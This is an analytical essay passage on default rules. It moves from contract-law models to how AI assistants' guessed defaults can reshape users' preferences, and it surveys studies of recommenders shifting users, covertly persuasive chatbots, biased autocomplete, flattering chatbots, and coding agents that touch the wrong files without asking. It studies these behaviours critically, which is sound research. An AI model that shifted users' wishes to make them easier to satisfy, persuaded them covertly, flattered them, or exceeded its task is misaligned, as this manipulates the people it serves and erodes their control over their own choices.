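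Willis concludes that a protective default will probably fail when four conditions hold: a firm has a strong motive to oppose it, the firm can reach the people who decide, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. The retirement plans did not meet the first condition, because employers and plan providers generally gained when workers joined. She argues that when all four hold, lawmakers need to regulate the product itself, for example by limiting the fee.

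### Leaving a default without knowing whether to

People can also opt out of a default on a guess, without anyone pushing them to. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar use a numerical model to show how this uninformed opt-out changes the choice of default. In terms of a warranty, the model assumes that 60% of buyers are $10 worse off with a broad warranty than a narrow one, after counting its higher price, that 40% are $20 better off, and that replacing the default costs $1.

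Suppose buyers know which group they are in. If the narrow warranty is the default, the 40% who prefer the broad one switch, and the average gain is 0.4 × (20 − 1) = $7.60. If the broad warranty is the default, the 60% who prefer the narrow one switch, and the average gain is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 1 = $7.40. The narrow warranty is the better default because fewer people pay to leave it. This is the usual argument for a majoritarian default.

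Now suppose buyers know only the percentages. A buyer expects to gain 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = $2 from the broad warranty. If the narrow one is the default, everyone pays $1 to switch, which leaves an average gain of $1. If the broad one is the default, everyone keeps it and gains an average of $2. The broad warranty is now the better default, although it is wrong for most buyers.

Buyers may also be able to pay to find out which group they are in. The information is worth $7.60 − $1 = $6.60 to them under the narrow default and $7.40 − $2 = $5.40 under the broad one, so the default affects whether they investigate.

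| Cost of finding out | Average gain, narrow default | Average gain, broad default |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $4.60 | $4.40 |
| $5.50 | $2.10 (they find out) | $2.00 (they don't) |
| $6.00 | $1.60 (they find out) | $2.00 (they don't) |
| $8.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

The narrow default is better when finding out costs less than $5.60, and the broad one is better above that. At $5.50, the narrow default is better because it is unattractive enough to make people investigate. It also makes them investigate at $6, but the information then costs more than it is worth to society, so getting people to inform themselves is not always an improvement.

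A good default can fail completely when people hold mistaken beliefs. If every buyer thinks they have an 80% chance of being in the group that loses from the broad warranty, its expected value seems to be −$4. When finding out which group they belong to is too expensive, they all pay $1 to leave the broad default, which then protects nobody. Something similar may have happened with overdrafts, since many customers who didn't expect to overdraw saw little harm in agreeing to the fee.

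The model leaves out people's attachment to the default. Uninformed buyers who start with the narrow warranty gain only $1 on average by switching, so an attachment worth slightly more than $1 would stop them from switching. They would then gain nothing, compared with $2 under the broad default. When information is expensive, attachment therefore strengthens the case for setting the default that is best on average, as long as people's beliefs are roughly accurate.

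### Choosing by type of term

These arguments suggest an order in which a lawmaker or drafter can work through the options.

1. Check whether an interested party can steer the choice. If one side writes the form and profits when people leave the default, a default alone will protect few of them. Take the wording and the timing of the choice out of that side's hands. If most people who leave would be harmed, regulate the term directly.
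2. Ask how much people differ. If most would choose the same term even when it isn't the default, and the rest would lose little by having it, use that term as a fixed default with an easy way out. A small majority with a slight preference should not outweigh a large minority with a strong one.
3. If people differ a lot, ask whether they will notice the term when they sign. If it matters in every contract and they understand it, make them choose. Between businesses, refusing to enforce an incomplete contract does this.
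4. If the event is rare and the term easy to overlook, let a court tailor it. This works only if the sums are large enough for someone to sue. For small consumer contracts, a personalized default is an alternative if there are reliable data from people who chose without a default.
5. If none of these options is practical, pick the fixed term that does least harm to the people who will keep it without thinking, and make mistakes easy to reverse.

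| Term | Likelihood of the event | Do people notice it? | Do people differ? | Who might steer the choice? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of goods | Certain | Yes | Greatly | Neither side | No enforcement without it |
| Excuse for impossibility | Low | Rarely | Somewhat | Whoever drafts the contract | Tailored default |
| Extra vacation | Certain | Yes | Greatly | The employer | Active choice on a neutral form |
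| Overdraft fees | High for a few people | Rarely | Greatly | The bank | Limit on fees, strict altering rule |
| Liability for late delivery | Low | Rarely | Greatly | The carrier | Tailored default, with prices for both terms |

Late delivery is the hardest case in the table. The event is rare and shippers differ, which favours a tailored default, but carriers write the standard forms and would soon replace that default with limited liability. A lawmaker could respond with an altering rule that allows a carrier to limit its liability only if it also quotes a price for full liability on the same page. Shippers would then compare the two terms before either was in place. A carrier could still defeat the rule by quoting a prohibitively high price for full liability, so someone would have to check the quotes against what late deliveries cost.

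## How an AI system's guesses can change the wishes it is guessing at

The law on late deliveries rarely changes, and most people encounter it only when something goes wrong. An AI assistant, by contrast, sets defaults many times a day, because almost every instruction leaves something open. Someone who asks for a summary of a report seldom says how long it should be, so the assistant sets an inferred default by guessing what length the user wants. If the assistant then treats the user's reaction as evidence of what they wanted all along, its guesses can shape the wishes it is trying to infer.

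### From silence to a stored preference

The loop has five steps:

1. A user asks for a summary and doesn't mention length.
2. The assistant writes a short one.
3. The user lets it stand.
4. The system records that she likes short summaries.
5. It makes the next summary short as well, and perhaps her emails and plans too.

The weak point is recording her silence as a preference. She may have liked the short summary, but she may also have been in a hurry or assumed that this was the normal length. She could have kept it for any of the reasons people keep a contract term.

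Some products already contain parts of this loop. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT writes a profile of each user from their conversations and updates it in the background. OpenAI gives the example of someone shopping for camera gear who doesn't have to describe her camera again. This is useful, and ChatGPT's guesses don't change which camera she owns, but they may change a preference such as a liking for short answers.

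The code editor Cursor suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the system handles over 400 million requests a day and that they train it on which suggestions people accept and reject. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar set-up, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does anything else or does nothing for ten seconds. Counting inaction as rejection is safer than counting it as approval. But pressing one key is easier than typing an alternative, so acceptance partly reflects how easy it is to accept.

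A stored preference can also affect what users see. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often assistants told the user what to do without explaining the trade-off, using 20 scenarios in which the user's choice depended on personal values. With a neutral memory, at most 3% of answers did so. The share was higher when the memory suggested that the user liked brevity, and highest when the researchers had planted a preference in it. A user who never sees the trade-off has fewer chances to discover that she would have chosen differently.

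Designers have a reason to trust behaviour over what people say. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the main reason they wanted help with a draft, but their choices depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. Systems built on their stated preferences did worse than systems that ignored those preferences. However, the experiment systematically varied the situation, whereas a log of accepted summaries records only how someone responded to the one default they got.

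### A toy model of the loop

Let A be short summaries and B long ones. Suppose users' preference for A over B is spread evenly from −5 to 5, so half prefer each. Whichever option is the default gains 2 points.

If A is the default, a user accepts it when her liking plus 2 is above zero, that is, when her liking is above −2. That covers 7 of the 10 points in the range, so 70% accept A. If B is the default, everyone with a liking below 2 accepts it, which is also 70%. Whichever length the designers guess first, most users will appear to agree with them. This apparent agreement is bias, because nobody's liking has changed and users would still split evenly in a neutral test.

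Now suppose that each period of using A also raises a user's liking for it by 0.5. A user who began at −1.9 reaches 0.1 after four periods. After this preference shift, everyone who accepted A prefers it, so 70% choose it even in a neutral test.

| Periods with A as the default | Accept A | Prefer A in a neutral test (bias only) | Prefer A in a neutral test (preference shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
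| 1 | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | 70% |

The acceptance rate is the same in every row, so the designers can't use it to tell bias from a preference shift. It stays at 70% because the users who reject A never use it and so never come to like it. If just seeing short summaries changed how much everyone liked them, acceptance would climb to 90% after four periods, and the designers might conclude that their system was getting better at guessing.

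If the users had started with B, 70% of them would have ended up preferring B. For the 40% of users who began between −2 and 2, the first guess determines what they later want.

Korobkin's effect appeared even when changing the term cost nothing extra, so letting users override an assistant may not stop its guesses from changing what they want.

Computer scientists call a prediction "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it helps to produce gives the same prediction. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies this idea to reward models, which are programs that predict which answers people will prefer. Repeated training is guaranteed to reach a single stable reward model only under certain mathematical conditions. The toy model has two stable guesses, A and B, because each produces the behaviour that seems to confirm it. A guess can be stable and still be the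 worse choice for users.

### Why tailoring may not help

Korobkin's case for tailored defaults depends on the parties not knowing the term while they bargain, so it may not support fitting an AI assistant's defaults to each user as a remedy. The user sees the assistant's guess within seconds, often before she has thought about the matter, and sees it again the next time.

An assistant also relies heavily on the user's own record, which its earlier guesses helped to create. This record can be misleading. Suppose that in the toy model the system starts everyone on A and then gives each user whatever she last chose. In the first round, 70% keep A and 30% switch to B. After that, nobody overrides the system's choice, so acceptance is 100%. Yet 20% of users, those with a liking between −2 and 0, are getting short summaries although they would choose long ones in a neutral test.

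If use also changes what people like, even the neutral test no longer detects a problem, because after four periods every user prefers the length she gets. The same would be true if the system had started with B, but 30% of users, rather than 70%, would then prefer short summaries.

An assistant can avoid creating attachment when the user never notices its choice, such as which of two similar code libraries to use deep inside a program. But the user's silence is then no evidence of what she wants, so the assistant should not record it as approval.

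### Many users and one system

The loop can also involve a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and *N* − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each user takes their own measurements and also draws on the AI's estimate, which is learned from all the users. They don't realise that this estimate partly repeats their own, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfidence.

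Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. The group fails to settle on the truth if

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1.

With 100 users and weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the left side is 2, so the weight of old evidence doubles on each pass through the loop and soon outweighs anything new. If the second weight is 0.05, the left side is 0.5, and the weight of old evidence halves on each pass.

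With only one user, the two weights multiplied together must exceed 1 for the system to go wrong, so at least one side has to trust the other more than itself. In this model, a system that learns separately from each person is therefore less likely to go wrong. The toy model doesn't support that conclusion, because its loop depends on habit instead of misplaced trust.

Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with ChatGPT. They found that the diversity of what users wrote dropped suddenly and lastingly after new versions were released, though in some cases it rose over time. Their mathematics concerns beliefs about a fact, so it applies better to a user's belief that short summaries tell her everything she needs than to her preference for short summaries, which can't be true or false.

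### Recommenders that change their users

Research on personalization has often assumed that preferences are exogenous, meaning that the assistant does not change them. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) observes that existing methods often treat preferences as stable and directly recoverable from a user's interactions. Newer work lets preferences change, but usually for reasons unrelated to the assistant. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), an agent records the user's preferences and updates the record when they change, such as when the user has a new favourite drink.

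Tests can build in the same assumption. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses simulated users whose changes are scripted in advance, including the old preference, the new one and the session after which it takes effect. An assistant can score well by noticing changes quickly, but the test cannot show whether the assistant would have caused any, because they all come from the script.

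Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already built a model without this assumption. In it, a recommender shows a user a list of items, she picks one, and the list influences what she will prefer next. If designers train the recommender to maximise engagement over a long period, it can do so by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

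The researchers proposed using a model trained on past lists and choices to predict these shifts before anyone deploys a new recommender. They tried two standards for judging the shifts: the preferences users began with, and "natural" preferences, which users would develop if the recommender showed them items at random. The table gives the scores from a simulation.

| Recommender | Judged by preferences at the time | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by "natural" preferences |
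|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement would have chosen the recommender that planned for engagement, which scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped to create but lowest by the other two standards.

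The penalty worked, but the researchers trained the penalized recommender on the same three scores they used to judge it, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%. And because the researchers designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would be rewarded, the figures can't show how often real recommenders do it.

### A formal model of changing wishes

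Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended this work from recommenders to AI systems in general. Their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, *s*;
- the user's possible cognitive states, *θ*, which cover preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- the actions the system can take, *a*;
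- the probability that an action moves the world and the user from one state to another;
- a reward function *R*<sub>*θ*</sub> for each cognitive state, which scores actions as a user in that state would.

The standard model has a single fixed reward function. Here the user's reward function can change, so she may score the same action differently now and later. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best under every reward function she could come to have.

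In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first one lowers his satisfaction by 100 points, measured by his original wishes, and each later one raises it by 100, measured by his new wishes. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each step, using the wishes he has at the time, will make him a believer if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would then disagree with his earlier self about whether the system should have done this.

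The researchers say that a system influences someone if that person's cognitive states develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every plan that is best under that objective influences that person.

This definition is hard to apply to defaults. An assistant writing a summary has to pick some length, just as a legal system has to have some defaults. Asking the user is the closest the assistant can come to doing nothing, but the question can influence her too. Carroll and colleagues accept that an inactive baseline is often hard to define, and advise more caution in those cases.

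They also prove a general result for a simple class of cases in which the user can change irreversibly. If the changed user would be more satisfied on average than the unchanged user could ever be, a system that maximises satisfaction as it occurs will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Limiting the system to planning one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because it would then have no reason to avoid clickbait, which wins a click now but loses the user's trust later.

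### Eight answers for one user

Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets that a system could aim for when wishes change. An invented user of the summary assistant shows how they differ. At first she prefers long summaries by 1 point. Each short summary she reads raises her liking for short ones by 0.5, and without the assistant her liking would stay the same. The assistant plans her next ten summaries. Each target scores a long summary as zero and a short one as her liking for short summaries, according to the wishes that target uses.

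| Target | Wishes that count | Score for ten short summaries | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | 12.5 | Short | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | Hers after the tenth | 40 | Short | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
| Initial | Hers before the first | −10 | Long | Can lock in her starting wishes |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | −10 | Long | Can't help her improve on them |
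| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, which the system must not alter | Ruled out | Long | May allow almost nothing |
| Myopic | Hers now, with no planning | −1 for the next one | Long | Allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Depends | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Ruled out | Long | May allow almost nothing |

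Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) permits a plan only if every version of the user would find it at least as good as having no system. A plan to give the user ten short summaries fails this test because the user as she was at the start would object to it.

Under the real-time target, the scores for the first five short summaries (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) add up to zero, so the assistant chooses short summaries if it plans for six or more. Under the final target, it chooses them if it plans for three or more. Judging everything by her later wishes therefore gives the assistant a reason to change those wishes even when it plans less far ahead.

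Training recommenders for long-term engagement comes close to the real-time target. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which is similar to the final target because a rater judges an answer after it has affected her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people.

Relying on the user's initial wishes doesn't always prevent influence, although it seems safest. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wishes will push him into poetry, which changes his wishes, and then keep him there while he is miserable.

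The main result is that each of the eight targets either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The evidence is a set of small invented examples, which show that a target can fail but not how often it would. These problems arise even though the researchers assumed that the system knows exactly what the user wants and how her wishes will change. Real systems have to guess both, but even perfect guesses would not solve the problem of choosing a target.

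### Limits on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take up the model and object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence as unavoidable and propose to limit it. One way is to compare the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. The gap must stay below one threshold at every moment, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay below another.

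After four short summaries, the invented user's gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. If the threshold for a single gap is 1, the assistant must stop after the second summary. Kanwal and Tran describe this threshold as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the user can move from the baseline. A user who moved by 0.1 at a time would still reach the threshold after ten summaries.

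The paper adds other conditions: the user should endorse what happened in hindsight, the system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. These are sensible, but the paper leaves others to choose the thresholds and the baseline. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention suits some cases badly, since someone with an addiction, for example, may need a system that changes what they want.

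### Before the default, after it or without it

Giving priority to the wishes people had before the default protects them from a system that creates demand for its own choices, but it also prevents them from learning that they might prefer something else. In the search-engine trial, many Google users rated Bing more highly after using it. An assistant bound by their earlier opinion would have kept them on Google, and they would not have found this out.

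The wishes people have after living with a default reflect what they have learned, but those wishes alone can't justify the default. In the toy model, most users end up endorsing whichever option, A or B, the system starts with. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that satisfying preferences that depend on the system "shapes people rather than serving them".

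The fairest standard seems to be what people would have wanted without the default, but nobody can observe that directly. The random recommender of 2022 was an attempt to approximate it, but a random feed also influences people. Even people who don't use an assistant learn what to want from colleagues, advertisements and other software.

No formula can settle the choice, because the same numbers can result from a good change or a bad one. The invented user may have discovered that short summaries contain all she needs, or the summaries may have worn down her patience for anything longer. In both cases her liking rises by 0.5 each time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues, for a similar reason, that designers must understand how a preference changed before deciding whether a system should follow it.

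*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests asking whether people still have real options, understand the consequences and can change their minds. For example, a user who used to want long summaries may come to like the short ones an AI system gives her. By the paper's standard, her new preference deserves weight if she has also read some long summaries lately and knows what the short ones leave out. If she has seen only short ones, her earlier preference should still count.

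The three standards agree about the 60% of users in the toy model who begin with a liking above 2 or below −2, because these users want the same length before the default, after it and without it. The standards disagree about the 40% in between. These users have little at stake at first, since none of them prefers either length by more than 2 points. But the invented user, who at first preferred long summaries by 1 point, prefers short ones by 4 points after ten of them. By then, switching her back to long summaries would feel like a real loss to her, even if the first short summary was only a guess.

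## Testing an AI system's defaults and correcting them

The figures for the user who came to like short summaries were assumptions. Researchers have tested something similar by having real people use AI systems that lean towards one view, then measuring the users' opinions. The effects range from tiny to substantial, but none of these systems set a default in the strict sense.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

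Autocomplete comes closest to a default, because the assistant puts words on the screen and the writer either accepts them or types something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

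An assistant can influence people partly by choosing which topics come up. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,290 sessions of writing about social media. An assistant with a positive view of social media mostly suggested topics such as global connections and access to news, while a critical one suggested addiction and bullying. The topics people wrote about shifted too. Dhingra explained the default pull similarly, proposing that an option on the screen prompts people to think of reasons for it.

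In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. After writing with a biased assistant, people expressed views closer to its position, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

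The researchers also warned some participants about the bias, before or after they wrote. Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Disclosure had also failed to weaken defaults in the experiments by Steffel and colleagues.

It is less clear why the suggestions work. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did, and that the researchers attribute this to people writing the biased views themselves. But according to Particle.news, views shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text, so writing the words can't be the whole explanation. The survey came right after the writing task, so it doesn't show whether the new views lasted.

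### Eight weeks of covert argument

A longer experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

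| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a five-point scale | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 percentage points |

The chatbot seldom made the covert argument. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to this version never saw a mention. But rarity explains only part of the difference in effect between the covert and open versions. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did encounter the covert argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

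A persuasive chatbot gives people reasons to change their minds, but only when the subject comes up, and a subject like basic income rarely does. A default gives people a result without reasons every time they use the feature. For example, an assistant that writes a weekly plan has to put the tasks in some order every time. The rarity that limited covert persuasion would therefore not limit a default.

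One result counts against the toy model of the feedback loop, in which each use of an option raises a user's liking for it by the same amount. The people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the covert argument received it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. No one has measured how repetition affects people's liking for a certain kind of plan, and it may work differently there than on opinions about government policy.

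Velez and colleagues also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. Because an influence can fade by 40% in three weeks, a test of defaults should measure people again after a break.

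### What coding agents choose when nobody specifies

Coding agents provide the best evidence of which defaults AI systems set, because their choices remain in the code. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. Among answers with a clear choice, the agent picked Stripe for payments 91% of the time and GitHub Actions for automated testing and release 94% of the time. Amplifying, the research firm that published the study, notes that the agent also installs and configures the tools it picks, so those tools end up in the shipped product.

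These defaults may not be majoritarian. Redux, a widely used tool for web applications, was the first choice in none of 88 answers. Market share is an imperfect guide to what developers want today, because it includes many old projects. But the picks also changed between versions of the model. For one kind of database tool in JavaScript projects, an older model chose Prisma 79% of the time, while a newer one always chose Drizzle. Developers' wishes are unlikely to have changed that much in the few months between the two models.

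In some tasks, an AI model's choice depends on details that should hardly matter, such as the order of the options. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had AI models shop for products. Being listed first raised a product's chance of selection by 90 percentage points with one small model and lowered it by 35 points with another. The order had no significant effect on people. These models were weak by current standards, but the result is a reason to check whether an assistant's guess changes when the options are reordered.

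An agent's first choice can also become the pattern for later ones. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four coding agents six choices between equally good ways to write a piece of code, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no earlier code to copy, the agents chose the same option in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the other option, they used that instead, also in 359 of 360 runs.

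This is useful when the existing code reflects someone's decision. But if an agent wrote the first file and nobody objected, later agents may follow a precedent that nobody chose. The project would then have its own version of the feedback loop, even without a stored profile of the user. Zhu and colleagues wrote the existing code themselves, so their experiment did not test this directly.

A written rule reliably overrode the precedent set by existing code when it named the wanted option and gave it priority over that code. Such a rule worked in 59 of 60 runs, while an example of the wanted code worked in only 38. A developer can therefore replace an unwanted default with one sentence, but noticing the default is harder.

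### When assistants ask

An assistant can ask a question instead of guessing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that how often it asks depends on the model and on the software that runs it. Many of the study's 2,208 instructions for maintaining computer systems left something out, such as which old file to delete. Across five combinations of model and software, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. One model asked three times as often in its maker's software as in another program.

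The agents asked more often when it was unclear which object an instruction referred to. The potential damage from a mistake made little difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64% when it could spread to other users. In more than half of the runs in which they acted, they touched the wrong object or did more than necessary. The models were small or are now outdated, and the researchers had switched off the usual requests for permission, so the rates probably differ in current products.

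Some developers tell agents not to ask about choices the user left open. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well agents build web applications, instructs them to settle such choices "silently" and counts any run that ends in a question as a failure. Tuning an agent to score well on such a test rewards it for guessing.

Asking questions before starting a task can be very valuable. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 programming tasks based on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each, and lets agents question a simulated client before they start.

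| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% of tasks passed | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

However, the simulated client answers from a complete, fixed list of requirements, which builds in the preference-exogeneity assumption. The benchmark measures how well an agent discovers existing wishes, but it can't show whether a question or a guess would have created them.

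Asking more questions isn't always better. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models left to decide when to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that compares several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods that ask about equally often can differ a lot in how well they recognise when a question is needed.

### A test of an assistant's defaults

Nobody appears to have tried Korobkin's design on an AI assistant's defaults. The closest work is *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), which applies the idea of status quo bias to chatbots. In its example, a diner would rather go with the restaurant a chatbot suggests than explore others.

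*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses online tracking to illustrate the gap such a test might find. Few people pay for privacy when tracking is the default, and few accept payment to be tracked when privacy is the default. An assistant's defaults could influence users' choices in the same way.

The following test is a new proposal. It uses weekly plans that an assistant can sort by deadline or by project, because most people probably have no fixed idea of which order is normal. Summary length would work less well because people already know how long a chatbot's answers usually are.

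1. Assign users at random to three groups. The first gets plans sorted by deadline, the second gets them sorted by project, and users in the third choose each time from two options in random order. Changing or choosing the order takes one click in every group.
2. After four weeks, give everyone $10 and measure what sorting by deadline is worth to them for the next month. Users in the deadline group state their willingness to accept (WTA) for giving it up, and those in the project group state their willingness to pay (WTP) to get it. The third group chooses between the two orders at each price, as the choosers did in the mug experiment. A price drawn at random then decides what each person gets, as in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism.
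3. Immediately afterwards, ask everyone which order they would choose if they were starting with a new assistant. This question has no default and involves no money.
4. Take the assistant away for a month, then ask the same question again.

Step 2 has to allow negative answers. Limited liability plainly helped NextDay, but some people would pay to be rid of sorting by deadline. The last two steps separate the explanations that the toy model's designers could not tell apart. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

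| Share sorting by deadline (deadline group / project group) | While the default applies | Neutral question at once | Neutral question after a month | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possible result | 70% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | Effort or inattention |
| Second possible result | 70% / 30% | 65% / 35% | 50% / 50% | An attachment that fades |
| Third possible result | 70% / 30% | 65% / 35% | 65% / 35% | A preference shift |

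The month's break will work only if users don't switch to another assistant with its own default order. The experimenters could give them plain, unsorted lists during the break. They should also let half of the users in each group try the other order for a week before the last question. If the gap disappears among these users, the others probably preferred their first order only because they had never tried the alternative.

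The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² people.

If 50% of the neutral group and 65% of the deadline group choose to sort by deadline, the experiment needs about 170 people per group. If a quarter of the participants drop out before the last question, the experimenters would need to recruit about 680 people for the three groups. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% would require about 1,560 people per group.

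Comparing the two default groups with each other takes fewer people. If each default moves users 15 points in its own direction, the comparison is between 65% and 35%, and about 40 people in each group are enough. But the neutral group is still needed to tell whether both defaults moved people or only one. Splitting the groups to test the week's trial would also require more people.

### Safeguards and their costs

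Designers can reduce the risk before anyone runs this test. Two of the safeguards in the table, asking the user and showing the assumption, are established ideas. The other three are proposals that still need testing for inferred defaults.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | Wrong guesses about wishes the user already has | Interruptions, and the wording may steer the answer |
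| Show the assumption | Defaults that survive because nobody noticed them | Longer answers that people may stop reading |
| Record whether the user stated a preference or only let a guess stand | Counting silence as approval | The assistant seems slower to learn |
| Let inferred defaults expire | Old guesses that last for years | The assistant forgets some correct guesses |
| Sometimes use the other option | Having evidence about only one default | Users get an option they dislike more often |

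A simple rule for when to ask is to weigh the inconvenience of the question against the expected harm from guessing. Suppose a question takes 30 seconds of the user's time. If the assistant has a 40% chance of sorting a plan wrongly, and re-sorting takes 20 seconds, guessing loses 8 seconds on average, so it should guess. If it has a 10% chance of deleting the wrong file, and restoring the file takes three hours, guessing loses 18 minutes on average, so it should ask. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested did not follow a rule like this, since the possible damage barely affected what they did.

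If the assistant repeats a guess about sorting in 200 plans, the expected loss is almost 27 minutes, so asking one question at the start is worthwhile. Asking then also lets the assistant record the user's stated preference before 200 sorted plans can influence it.

An easier option is for the assistant to show its assumption, for example by adding a line such as "sorted by deadline" with a button to change it. This should help people who never noticed the choice, but the failed warnings in the autocomplete experiments suggest that it won't undo an influence on what they want. When the choice depends on the user's personal values, producing the answer in two stages may help. In one comparison in *Remembered as Brief*, this reduced the share of answers that decided for the user from 60% to 15% for one model and from 40% to zero for another.

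An assistant could record where a preference came from by adding just one label to the user's profile. It would store "she asked for short summaries" separately from "she didn't object to short summaries" and apply only the first to emails and plans. It would have to ask or guess again more often, which some users would find tiresome.

Putting an expiry date on a default does little by itself. If the assistant drops its guess that a user likes short summaries and then makes the same guess again, she will probably accept it again. When the default expires, the assistant should instead ask a neutral question or try the other option.

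Varying the default provides the best evidence, because it shows what the same person does under both options. Suppose the assistant sorts 10 of a user's next 100 plans the other way. If she changes nine of them back, which takes about three minutes, she has a settled preference, like the consistent choosers in the retirement plan. If she leaves all 10 alone, she accepts whatever she gets, and the assistant should delete the preference it had recorded.

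Varying the default choice works badly for some tasks. Programmers want the code in one project to follow one pattern, so an agent should vary its choice only between new projects. It should never experiment with choices that are hard to reverse, such as which data to delete.

### Who may change an AI system's default

AI companies' published rules for their models also work as altering rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. It describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor an application's developer has stated a preference, and it separates them from hard rules.

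| Type of rule | Example | How users and developers can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | They can't |
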